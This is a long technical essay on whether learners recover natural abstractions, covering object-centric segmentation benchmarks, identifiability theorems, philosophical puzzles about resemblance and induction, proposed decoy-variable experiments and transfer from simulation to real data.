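$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

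The first sum counts pairs of pixels that share a group in both groupings, and $E$ is the number of such pairs expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores 0 on average.

Suppose two objects have three pixels each, and a model puts one pixel of the second object in the first object's group. Four pairs of pixels are together in both the true and predicted groupings. The number expected by chance is $6 \times 7/15 = 2.8$, and the maximum is 6.5. The score is $(4-2.8)/(6.5-2.8) = 0.32$, which is low for one misplaced pixel because the objects are so small.

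Most papers report the foreground version, which ignores background pixels. Suppose the model separates the two objects perfectly, but the image also has ten background pixels, and the model assigns five of them to each object. The foreground ARI is 1, while the ARI over all 16 pixels is 0.07. Slot Attention often makes this mistake, since it typically spreads a uniform background over all its slots. The score also depends only on the masks, so it doesn't measure whether a slot contains the object's shape or position in a usable form.

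### From plain scenes to textured ones

On plain scenes, the foreground scores are excellent. Locatello and colleagues report these averages, in per cent, over five runs:

| Model | CLEVR, up to 6 objects | Multi-dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary network in place of Slot Attention | 60.4 | 60.3 |

The last row is a control that uses the same encoder, but an ordinary network produces the slots in a fixed order, without competition. The architecture therefore matters a great deal, and these results don't show that a generic learner would separate the objects equally well.

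Karazija and colleagues tested a wider set of models on CLEVR and on their textured scenes. They used *intersection over union*, which divides the overlap between a true and a predicted mask by the area that either one covers, and which does take the background into account. They also tested the models trained on ClevrTex on camouflaged scenes, in which every object is made of the same material as the background. These are the average scores in per cent:

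| Model | CLEVR | ClevrTex | Camouflaged scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GNM | 59.9 | 42.3 | 17.6 |
| IODINE | 45.1 | 29.2 | 17.5 |
| Slot Attention | 36.6 | 22.6 | 19.8 |
| MONet | 30.7 | 19.8 | 10.5 |

The drop in Slot Attention's score is weak evidence, because its CLEVR score had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Its low CLEVR average mostly reflects the background problem. GNM's drop is better evidence, since its scores fell by 18 points and varied by less than 4. GNM and SPAIR detect objects in small patches of the image, which keeps their masks compact. On textured scenes, SPAIR detected no objects and predicted only background.

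Five of the ten models did worse with textured objects on a plain background than with plain objects on textured backgrounds. IODINE, for example, scored 23.8% on the first and 39.9% on the second, and GNM scored 26.5% and 49.8%. The other five did worse with textured backgrounds. MONet's score fell from 38.7% to 23.7%, and SPAIR failed whenever the background was textured.

The model that segmented scenes best also didn't reconstruct them best. On ClevrTex, GNM's masks were about twice as accurate as MONet's, although its squared reconstruction error was more than twice as large. Karazija and colleagues suggest that ignoring confusing detail may help a model find the objects. Similarly, networks trained to reproduce data from the dimer model of magnetism missed the variables that mattered at large scales.

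### Real photographs

In *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023), Yang and Yang extended tests they had first published in 2022. They trained more than 200 models from scratch, using MONet, IODINE, Slot Attention and an older model called AIR. All four did well on synthetic scenes and failed on real photographs. They failed even after the researchers cut out the objects and placed them on blank backgrounds, so background clutter can't fully explain the failure.

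To find the cause, they altered the photographs one property at a time and retrained the models:

- Filling each object with its own average colour greatly improved the results for almost all the models.
- Giving the objects in a picture clearly different textures also helped a lot.
- Smoothing the objects' outlines helped a little.
- Making the objects the same size helped AIR, but made less difference to the others.

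With all four changes together, the photographs consisted of smooth, evenly coloured blobs of similar size, and every model did as well on them as on synthetic scenes. This is strong evidence about the cause because the researchers altered the photographs directly, rather than comparing datasets that differ in many ways.

Yang and Yang conclude that the models' built-in assumptions don't match real objects. MONet groups pixels mainly by colour, while Slot Attention uses features learned from both colour and position. In CLEVR, each compact patch of uniform colour is an object, so a model that finds such patches gets a nearly perfect score. In a photograph, a striped shirt contains many patches, and two grey coats side by side may look like a single patch.

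The training signal encourages slots to group pixels by colour. Suppose each slot could store only one shade of grey, with black as 0 and white as 1, and a scene contains two objects that are each half black and half white. If each slot covers one object, the shade that minimises squared error is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 at every pixel. If one slot covers both black halves and the other covers both white halves, the error is zero. When one object is all black and the other all white, grouping by object and grouping by colour give the same result. Real slots can store more than one shade, so grouping by object adds less error than in this example, but the training signal still favours grouping by colour.

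"Colour" here has to include brightness. Slot Attention scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR, where the objects were still fairly uniform patches. It scored 69.4% on a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on black, where the objects don't differ in colour or brightness. So it can use shape and position alone to some extent, but much less reliably than colour or brightness.

High scores on CLEVR are therefore weak evidence that these models recovered objects. The networks that classified gauge-theory configurations had a similar shortcut, since they could get every label right by checking small squares without learning about global loops.

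### When recovery is provable

The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data does not rule out learners that exploit how the world turns hidden variables into observations. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to prove that objects can be recovered. It describes a scene with $K$ groups of hidden variables $z_1,\dots,z_K$, one group per object, and a smooth, invertible function $f$ that turns them into pixels. The proof places two conditions on $f$.

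*Compositionality* requires each pixel to depend on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when object $k$ changes slightly, then

$$I_k(z)\cap I_j(z)=\varnothing \quad \text{for } k\neq j.$$

*Irreducibility* requires the parts of an object to share information. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in $S$ with respect to the hidden variables. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can change. For any division of an object's pixels into two parts $S_1$ and $S_2$,

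$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1\cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}.$$

For example, a ball might have three hidden variables: horizontal position, vertical position and colour. If all three affect both halves of the ball, each half has rank 3. The whole ball also has rank 3, which is less than the sum of the halves' ranks, 6. Two separate balls together have rank 6, the same as the sum of their ranks, so they don't meet the condition and the definition doesn't treat them as one object.

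Under these conditions, a learner recovers the objects if it can reconstruct every scene exactly and each pixel in its reconstruction depends on at most one slot. It recovers them up to the order of the slots and an invertible transformation within each slot. The proof relies on the slots' limited capacity. Suppose there are three balls, each described by three numbers, and the learner has three slots of three numbers each. A slot can't hold two whole balls because that would take six numbers. If a ball were split between two slots, both would have to store the information its parts share, so the total needed would exceed the nine numbers available.

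The theorem does not assume that objects are statistically independent. Brady and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the presence of a coffee cup makes a table more likely even though the two are separate objects. But real scenes break compositionality when a pixel depends on more than one object. This happens when an object is seen through coloured glass, in reflections, and at the borders where one object hides another. It presumably happens with shadows too, since one object's position then affects the pixels of another.

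Texture, however, doesn't violate either condition. A brick-patterned cube can be as compositional and irreducible as a red one, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures on ClevrTex. The theorem applies only to learners that reconstruct images perfectly, and the models produced blurred or flat images on ClevrTex. When the reconstruction error is large, grouping by colour can still be the best compromise.

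The theorem also requires each of the learner's slots to have exactly as many numbers as an object has hidden variables. Popular models use larger slots. Brady and colleagues used slots of 16 numbers when they trained three kinds of model on images of simple sprites with five properties each. Models with lower reconstruction error and less overlap between slots generally recovered the objects better, as the theory predicts. But the slots also contained some information about other objects, which the decoder apparently ignored, so a model can produce clean masks even when its slots don't fully separate the objects.

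### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Changing what the model reconstructs can make it less likely to group by colour. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps Slot Attention but reconstructs the features that another network computes from the image. That network learned from ImageNet photographs, without using their labels, through a method called DINO. Its features tend to be similar across a whole object even when the colours vary, so grouping by object now gives a low reconstruction error.

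On MOVi-C and MOVi-E, ordinary Slot Attention did about as well as dividing the image into regular blocks, and DINOSAUR did much better. But k-means clustering of the DINO features also beat Slot Attention, so part of the grouping was already in the features. Those features were learned from ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one main object, chosen and framed by a person. DINOSAUR therefore benefits from human choices about what to photograph, even though it uses no labels. This makes it harder to interpret as a test of whether objects can be recovered from a simulated world alone.

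Its results on photographs also vary with the score used. When Yang and Yang tested it on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, its foreground ARI was 51.1%. But when a mask had to overlap a true object by more than half to count, only 9.7% of its masks were correct, and it found 16.6% of the objects. It often split objects when it had spare slots, and it broke the background into fragments.

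Motion is another signal that doesn't depend on uniform colour. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, trained a network to group pixels in still images by learning which pixels move together. They report a substantial improvement over earlier label-free methods on synthetic scenes and real robotics images. Grouping by motion is closer to the idea behind natural abstractions than grouping by colour, because an object's parts keep moving together even when their colours differ.

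### Whether segmentation models have settled the matter

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that the field has largely achieved its original goal by other means. General segmentation models can divide a picture into objects, and an ordinary image network can then encode each object separately. They compared two such models, HQES and SAM, with slot-based methods. Besides foreground ARI, they report *mean best overlap*, which finds the predicted mask that best fits each object and averages the intersection over union. These are the scores in per cent:

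| Model | MOVi-C, foreground ARI | MOVi-C, best overlap | MOVi-E, foreground ARI | MOVi-E, best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models had not trained on MOVi scenes, and the gap is widest on the score that penalises badly fitting masks. The argument is persuasive as engineering advice, and someone who needs object masks should probably use a segmentation model.

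Rubinstein and colleagues also show that separating objects can help with classification when backgrounds are misleading. On Waterbirds, a test in which birds appear against unusual backgrounds, cutting out the object with HQES raised accuracy on the hardest group from 83.6% to 96.0% when they used the correct label to choose which mask to classify. When they chose the mask without the label, accuracy was 86.8%. They treat the choice of mask as an unsolved problem.

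The comparison doesn't answer the main question for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is whether a learner would arrive at the human concept of an object without being shown it. Segmentation models learn from example masks, which ultimately reflect people's judgements about what counts as an object. Their success shows only that a network can learn this concept and apply it to new scenes. Rubinstein and colleagues question whether the field should insist on unsupervised learning, and point out that infants have motion and depth cues. That is a fair point about infants, but unlike those cues, which come from the world, a mask comes from a person who already has the concept.

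Their paper also defends the synthetic benchmarks. When researchers know each object's true position and colour, they can test directly whether a representation encodes the objects separately, whereas with real images they have to rely on masks and probes. Slots may also have uses beyond masks. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes slot-based models that predict video by learning how each object moves and interacts.

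Work on slots has continued since the challenge. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still describe existing slot methods as too sensitive to low-level features, and report that adding higher-level information improves several of them on simulated and real images. Among the methods proposed in 2026, *When Slots Compete* merges slots, *QASA* adapts their number, *MUFASA* uses several layers of features, and *Dual-State Slot Attention* separates an object's appearance from its identity in video.

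A cleaner test of recovery would train the feature network itself on rendered scenes with many objects, so that no photographer had singled out any of them. The experimenter could then compare DINOSAUR's slots with k-means clusters of the same features, and use the camouflaged scenes to check whether either method still depended on differences in material.

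## Whether worlds built by people can test naturalness

People built every world described so far, designed the learners and chose the scores, so a sceptic could argue that success in these worlds shows very little. For example, builders of synthetic scenes believe that the world consists of objects. They render objects, train a network with a slot for each one, and count it as a success when each slot holds an object. If human assumptions enter at every stage, recovery may show only that the learner and the builder share assumptions, not that a very different mind would arrive at our concepts unaided.

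### Where the builder's assumptions enter

The builder decides which variables the world contains, how they show up in the data, and what counts as success. These choices affect planted and derived variables differently.

The objection that people chose the variables is most serious when the builder planted them. It has less force for the Ising model, because nobody wrote magnetisation into it. But physicists study the Ising model partly because it has a simple order parameter that they can calculate. Worlds chosen this way are a biased sample, and they will make short summaries look more common than they are. This bias doesn't explain why a learner in one of these worlds found the summary.

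How experimenters choose to represent the variables in the data affects both kinds equally. In the XY model, principal component analysis measured the number of vortices only after the experimenters had themselves located the vortices and stopped recording which way each one turned.

The definition of success also affects both kinds. For derived variables, the main risk is that the theorists' list is incomplete. For both, the experimenter has to decide which relabellings to allow. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the extreme case of a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled variable carries all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent under the uniqueness theorem for natural latents, even though nobody could recognise one in the other. An experimenter who wants recognisable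 concepts therefore has to limit how difficult the translation may be, and the theorem does not set that limit.

### Coordinates that create or destroy shared information

Every definition of a natural abstraction starts from a division of the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner show why the choice of division matters, using the example of two particles on a line that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's, so describing the pair by their positions gives redundant information. But one could equally well describe them by their centre of mass and their separation. Only the centre of mass then reveals which side the pair is on, so that information is no longer redundant.

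They conclude that no redundant information is left, which is true only for some distributions. Suppose a coin flip picks the side, and each particle then lands at random within a metre of the origin on that side. The two positions share exactly 1 bit. The centre of mass and the separation still share about 0.44 bits, because a pair centred very near the origin must be close together. But none of that information is about the side, so the example still supports their point.

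The same thing can happen with many parts. In the earlier world of 100 noisy copies of a hidden bit, suppose we keep the first cell and replace each of the others with a 1 if it differs from the first and a 0 if it matches. No information is lost, since applying the same rule again restores the original row. But now no group of entries reveals anything about the hidden bit unless it includes the first. The two halves of the row instead share information about whether noise flipped the first cell. About 90% of the other entries are 1s if it did, and about 10% if it didn't. This trivial piece of noise has become the natural latent, and a perfect predictor reading the new row would track it rather than the hidden bit. A simulated magnet can be recoded in the same way, so derived variables are just as vulnerable.

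This is a serious problem for the definitions, but I don't think it makes the choice of variables arbitrary. Noise in any one cell changes only one entry in the original row, but noise in the first cell changes all 100 entries in the recoded row. If each cell also affects its neighbours, recoding turns a short local rule into one in which every entry depends on the first. A builder could therefore prefer the variables in which causes act locally. Chan, Lang and Jenner think it is extremely speculative that practical settings have one right choice of variables, and point out that there is no good theory for extracting it. Locality is a place to start, although it wouldn't settle their own example, since physicists use both descriptions of the two particles.

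### Ugly ducklings and grue emeralds

Philosophers found a more general version of this problem decades ago. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" concerns how many properties two things have in common. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the argument works by counting. If there are $n$ fully specific ways for a thing to be, any set of them defines a property, so there are $2^n$ properties. Two things that differ have

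$$2^{n-2}$$

properties in common, and each has another $2^{n-2}$ that the other lacks. If resemblance is the share of properties in common, it is always

$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A die roll has $n=6$ possible results and 64 properties, such as "lands on an even number" and "lands on one or five". A one shares 16 of these properties with a two and 16 with a six. By the same count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another.

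Most of these properties seem artificial, but Blumson argues that several well-known ways of excluding them fail. One influential theory leaves each thing with at most one property, so nothing resembles anything else. He instead weights properties by how natural or important they are. That may be right about resemblance, but an experimenter can't use it to find out which properties are natural.

A simulated world supplies some weights of its own, because some microstates are much more probable than others. The definition of a natural latent uses these probabilities instead of counting properties, which partly answers the theorem. But with planted variables, the builder chose the probabilities, and with either kind of variable, the definition still requires the world to be divided into parts.

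Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds concerns which patterns one should expect to continue. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. A thousand observed green emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for the next emerald. "Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions observation, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention observation to define "green". The recoded row of cells has the same symmetry, since one recipe converts each description into the other. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

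In a simulated world, a learner could store a variable that matches the planted one in every training example but differs from it in new conditions. A learner with this "wrong" variable fails because the builder decides what happens in those conditions. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have a longer record of using it in successful generalisations. If entrenchment were the only reason to prefer "green", a learner that preferred it would only have picked up a human habit. The builder has less control over the answer with derived variables, because the same low-level rules determine what happens in the new conditions.

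### Agents with different tasks and senses

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood (2024) argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar. He imagines a 6 × 6 grid of black and white pixels and an agent that moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Agent A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B scores a point for each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square and each white pixel on the rim. If both have to use short programs, A should end up with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B with "inner square" and "rim".

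These concepts are statistically independent. The inner square contains 8 of the 18 pixels in the top half and 8 of the 18 in the bottom half, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. A board that is perfect for A earns 18 of 36 points from B, the same as a random board earns on average.

Harwood gives similar examples for systems with different sensors, environments or memory limits. He writes that if convergence requires all of these to be similar, the hypothesis comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems share abstractions if they are the same in every respect.

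The pixel world is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Each game starts from a random board, so no pixel carries information about any other, and neither "top half" nor "rim" summarises anything about the starting boards. One reader of the essay pointed out that the regions exist only in the scoring rules, and that if both agents played on one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. Harwood's example is still a good warning for builders, because an experimenter who trained only agents of type A would find "top half" in all of them and could easily mistake this for convergence.

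Another reader, defending the hypothesis, replied that it should be tested on agents with different goals and constraints, and that a lack of convergence among them would count against it. In this view, each environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or narrow agents use different parts of the set, while very capable agents with broad goals can use nearly all of it. An agent can also do without abstractions by simulating everything, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. This view makes the hypothesis much less trivial, but also harder to test in a toy world, where the agents are all narrow and a network often has enough compute to simulate everything.

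In 2024, Martín Soto used the example of a gas to ask Wentworth whether natural abstractions depend on the observer. Pressure seems natural to people because they care about large-scale behaviour, but someone who cared only about the position of one particular particle would apparently have no use for it. Wentworth replied that observers don't get to choose which large-scale variables to track. Because the gas is chaotic, its pressure, volume and temperature still summarise everything an ordinary observer can know about its later state, including that particle's position. Soto concluded that natural abstractions must then depend on the observer's sensors, and Wentworth agreed. He said this didn't worry him because capable agents extend their senses, as people did with thermal cameras, and can pick up new abstractions when they need them.

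How much the sensors matter depends on whether the world is chaotic. In the line of billiard balls described earlier, each collision multiplies an error by ten, so measuring ten more decimal places lets an observer forecast only ten more collisions. After a thousand collisions, that observer is left with the same summary as a less precise one. In a world without chaos, the more precise observer keeps the advantage indefinitely, and the builder's choice of sensor can determine which summary is best.

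### Patterns that nobody intended

Generating worlds at random can reduce the builder's influence. Wentworth's random Gaussian networks had no intended concepts, yet distant parts of them still had short summaries. There are only 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, so a study can cover them all. The builder of a random world still has some influence, because they choose the class of worlds to sample from. In his main experiment, for example, Wentworth linked only neighbouring points. But that choice is easier to defend than a world made of cubes and spheres, because locality is a feature of our universe.

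Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test of whether a pattern is real that doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. The paper shows six frames of 900 dots, all produced by a program that drew five black bars and added different amounts of noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a sender can instead transmit "five bars" and a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of this sort is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anybody can find it. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern. If it flips half of them, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so the bars no longer count as a real pattern, even though the program drew them the same way.

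By this standard, planting a variable doesn't make it real. A learner isn't wrong to miss a planted variable that is drowned out by noise, and it succeeds if it finds a useful regularity the builder never noticed. Dennett also distinguishes useful abstractions from merely well-defined ones. An object's centre of gravity helps predict how the object will move. "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but doesn't help predict anything of interest.

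The test supports the claim that summaries can exist independently of the people who look for them, but it gives much less support to convergence. Dennett himself thought that creatures with other senses or interests might readily see patterns that are invisible to us. The test also admits a great many patterns. In the recoded row of cells, for example, both the hidden bit and the flip of the first cell can shorten the description. The philosopher James McAllister raises the related problem of how to tell which of the many patterns in a data set are evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

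Defenders of the hypothesis can also reply that it was never meant to cover every possible world. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that redundant information clearly isn't low-dimensional in all mathematical structures, and that the claim is about our universe. If learners disagree in a world unlike ours, that therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but by the same reasoning, success in such a world is only weak support. The reply also makes the hypothesis too easy to defend if nobody describes the relevant class of worlds before seeing the results. Harwood complained that people readily agreed that many systems don't converge, and then didn't count this as evidence against the hypothesis.

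### A world with ten decoys

A builder can plant decoys alongside the real target to test whether a learner simply returns whatever was planted. A good decoy has the same entropy as the target and is just as easy to compute, but has little redundancy. Parity would be a poor decoy, since a network might miss it only because it is hard to learn. The magnetism experiments that rewarded long-range information used pairs of spins coupled only to each other, which are better decoys.

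In one possible design for a sequence, each world is a row of 110 cells, divided into ten patches of eleven. The builder flips eleven fair coins. One sets a global bit $G$, and the others set local bits $D_1,\dots,D_{10}$, one for each patch. In every patch, the first ten cells are copies of that patch's local bit and the last is a copy of $G$. Noise flips each copy with probability 0.1.

All eleven bits have one bit of entropy and ten equally noisy copies. Each is also worth the same amount to a perfect predictor, about 4.3 bits per world. They differ only in where their copies are:

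| | Global bit $G$ | A local bit $D_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Noisy copies | 10, one per patch | 10, all in one patch |
| Uncertainty left after seeing the first five patches | 0.04 bits | almost none if $k \le 5$, otherwise 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left after seeing the last five patches | 0.04 bits | almost none if $k \ge 6$, otherwise 1 bit |

The two halves of the row are independent given $G$. $G$ is therefore close to a natural latent over the halves, and the local bits are not.

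The experimenter trains recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next cell, stops them at the end of the fifth patch, and fits linear probes for $G$ and for the local bits $D_1$ to $D_5$. At that point, the local bits are slightly easier to read from the raw cells, since a majority vote gets each of them right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% for $G$. But the local bits no longer help with prediction, while $G$ will help in every remaining patch.

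If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for these learners, the probe for $G$ should score close to 99%, and the probes for the finished local bits should do no better than on an untrained network of the same size. Swapping in the internal state from a world with the opposite $G$ should move the forecast for the last cell of the next patch from about 0.1 to about 0.9, or the reverse, and leave the other forecasts unchanged. The pattern should hold across random seeds and in both architectures. Finding that the finished local bits remained as readable as $G$ would count against the hypothesis, because the networks would then be keeping a record of everything instead of a small set of summaries. Finding that some networks predicted well without any compact representation of $G$ would also count against it. A transformer might do this by attending to the earlier cells each time.

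The experimenter should fix the network's size in advance, because size affects what the network stores. A recurrent network with room for only one variable should ignore $G$. It saves about 43 bits per world by using that room for each local bit in turn, while storing $G$ would save only 4.3. This is another reason to doubt that a narrow channel always favours the natural latent. But a very large network doesn't need to erase anything. The fairest test would use networks just large enough to predict almost perfectly.

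A positive result would answer part of the sceptic's objection. The builder planted all eleven bits in the same way, so planting can't explain why the networks kept only one. A further control is to shuffle the cells into a single random order, use that order for every world, and retrain. Most of the local bits would then have copies throughout the row, and a network stopped halfway should keep them too. If it did, that would show that the layout of the world determines which variables survive. The builder still chooses the layout, though, and a learner that ignores position, such as principal component analysis, should not favour $G$ whether or not the cells are shuffled.

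### Empty worlds, rival summaries and sealed lists

The control that removes the variable from the world applies here too. The builder can replace each copy of $G$ with an independent coin flip, leave the rest unchanged, and check that the readout no longer shows a variable that spans the row.

Worlds with two valid summaries can be used to test whether natural abstractions form a discrete set. Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a rotating gear, whose speed and temperature can both be estimated from many small patches. So can any weighted mixture of the two, and existing definitions don't explain why the mixtures are less natural. An experimenter could plant two such variables, train many networks that can each store only one number, and see what they store. Most networks should store one variable or the other if the set is discrete, while an even spread of mixtures would mean it isn't.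 The planted variables wouldn't be identifiable if both were normally distributed with equal variance. Rule 90, which has three exact coarse-grainings, allows a similar test without planted variables.

Finally, different people can build the worlds and score the learners. The builders would seal their list of variables and the class of relabellings they accept. A second group would train the learners, extract whatever variables they could, and submit them before opening the list. The work on rule 54 is a partial precedent, since the filter picked out the known particles without being given the rule. To give credit for good summaries missing from the list, the scorers could also measure the mediation and redundancy errors of each submitted variable directly. Both groups would still be human and would probably have studied the same physics, so it would help to have a program draw some of the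 worlds at random. The builders would then have no favourite answer to seal for those worlds.

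## Why results in simulated worlds may not carry over to real data

A learner could recover every known variable in a simulated world and still fail on real data. Even if a network trained in simulation fails on real data, the training method that did best in simulation might still be the best one for training on real data. A theory developed for a simulated world might also correctly predict a measurement on real data, even if nobody reuses the network or the method. Researchers have tested whether networks, methods and theories carry over, with very different results.

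### One robot arm, simulated and photographed

For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) built a closed box containing a robot arm that holds an object. They varied seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera's height, the background colour, and the angles of the arm's two joints. They photographed all 1,036,800 combinations. They rendered the same combinations twice, once with simplified graphics and once so realistically that the images look almost identical to the photographs.

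They trained 90 networks on each version, using the six methods that Locatello and colleagues had tested. Networks trained on the simplified images failed completely to reconstruct the photographs. Those trained on the realistic images almost always got the background, the camera height and the arm's position right, but often got the object wrong. Both groups were much worse at separating the factors in the photographs than networks trained on photographs were.

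The choice of method and settings transferred better. Gondal and colleagues picked the method and settings that scored best in simulation and compared them with a random choice on photographs. Those picked using realistic simulated images beat the random choice 72% of the time, and those picked using simplified images beat it 78% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no transfer. The six-point difference may be noise, since there were only three random seeds per setting, but the extra realism brought no visible advantage.

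This was an easy test, because only the appearance of the images changed. The photographs contained the same seven factors as the simulations, with every combination appearing equally often. Data collected outside such a controlled setup would rarely cover the factors so completely and evenly.

### Correlated factors

Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can imagine a tall person with short ones. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 networks to test whether learners represent such correlated factors separately. They sampled images so that two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, tended to increase together, while the other factors stayed independent.

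The training methods assume that a network's internal coordinates are independent. A network that stored size and angle separately would therefore expect combinations that never occur in the data, and would fit the data less well. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a network can fit correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the factors. For example, if $E$ and $N$ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, treating them as independent costs

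$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-0.9^2) \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

per example. If their variances are equal, storing $E+N$ and $E-N$ instead avoids this cost, because the sum and the difference really are independent.

The researchers scored how hard it was to separate the two correlated factors in the trained networks, with higher scores meaning more mixing:

| Images | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical uncorrelated pair |
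|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 3D shapes | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Flat shapes | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large for the coloured 3D shapes but small for the other two sets, so its size depends heavily on the images.

It was also fairly easy to repair. For the 3D shapes, correcting the trained networks with 100 labelled examples cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often separated the factors perfectly. A simulator can produce such pairs on demand, but in real data the nearest equivalent is probably neighbouring video frames.

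One network mixed size and angle but could still reconstruct combinations it had never seen, so it had kept the information. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents allows this kind of mixing, but mixing makes translation harder, because someone looking for "height" inside the network might find only "overall size".

### Unlisted factors and rare features

The robot-arm networks had ten internal coordinates for seven factors. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows how many factors there are. A network with too few coordinates has to merge or drop some factors, while one with spare coordinates can store variation that nobody has listed as a factor. Even the robot arm's box had unlisted variation, since a crack in the floor appears in the photographs but not in the realistic renderings.

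Networks trained to reconstruct images tend to neglect factors that change few pixels. The best of the robot-arm networks separated camera height and background colour fairly well, but did poorly with some shapes (such as cones and pyramids) and colours (such as olive and brown). Gondal and colleagues suggest this is because these differences affect fewer pixels. People usually care more about the object than the background, so a low reconstruction error can hide the loss of the most useful concepts.

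Rare features cause a similar problem. Many simulated worlds make every variant equally common, so a network sees each one often. But suppose a million features follow Zipf's law, with the $k$th most common appearing in proportion to $1/k$. A network that had learned only the 1,000 most common features would recognise about 52% of all occurrences while missing 99.9% of the features. An experiment with 50 equally common features can't show whether a network misses rare ones.

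### Summaries that hold only over certain distances

Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the Telephone Theorem's infinite-distance limit leaves out everyday abstractions such as a gear's rotation speed, which matters across a room but not across a galaxy.

The limit quickly becomes misleading. Suppose a chain of people passes on the result of a fair coin flip, and each person gets it wrong 1% of the time. The message still carries 0.56 bits about the original flip after 10 steps, but only 0.013 bits after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000. In the limit there is no summary, although the result is clearly worth knowing for someone ten steps away.

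In a simulated world, the builder can fix the distance between what the learner sees and what it has to predict, so there may be one correct summary. A learner in the real world has to predict things at many distances, and the best summary changes with the distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or form a continuum.

Synthetic grammars are built with separate levels. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the correlation between two visible symbols falls one step each time their nearest common ancestor is a level higher. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, attribute these steps to the model's fixed tree and equally likely rules. In Shakespeare's plays, they found that the correlation between characters falls roughly as a power of the distance, without such steps.

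More recent evidence also suggests that levels in text blend into one another. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that language models' predictions of English text kept improving with more context, up to about 10,000 characters. There may still be partial boundaries between levels. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) found that correlations in Wikipedia articles fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and at another beyond that.

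A gas has an unusually clear boundary between levels of detail. After enough collisions, a forecast made from the gas's energy can be improved only by tracking every particle. With a tree, many intermediate details help us predict what it will do, including its species, age, health and soil. Two learners could reasonably stop at different levels of detail and end up with different concepts. Recovering energy from a simulated gas is therefore weak evidence that learners will converge on concepts like "tree" or "window".

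### A toy model's prediction about photographs

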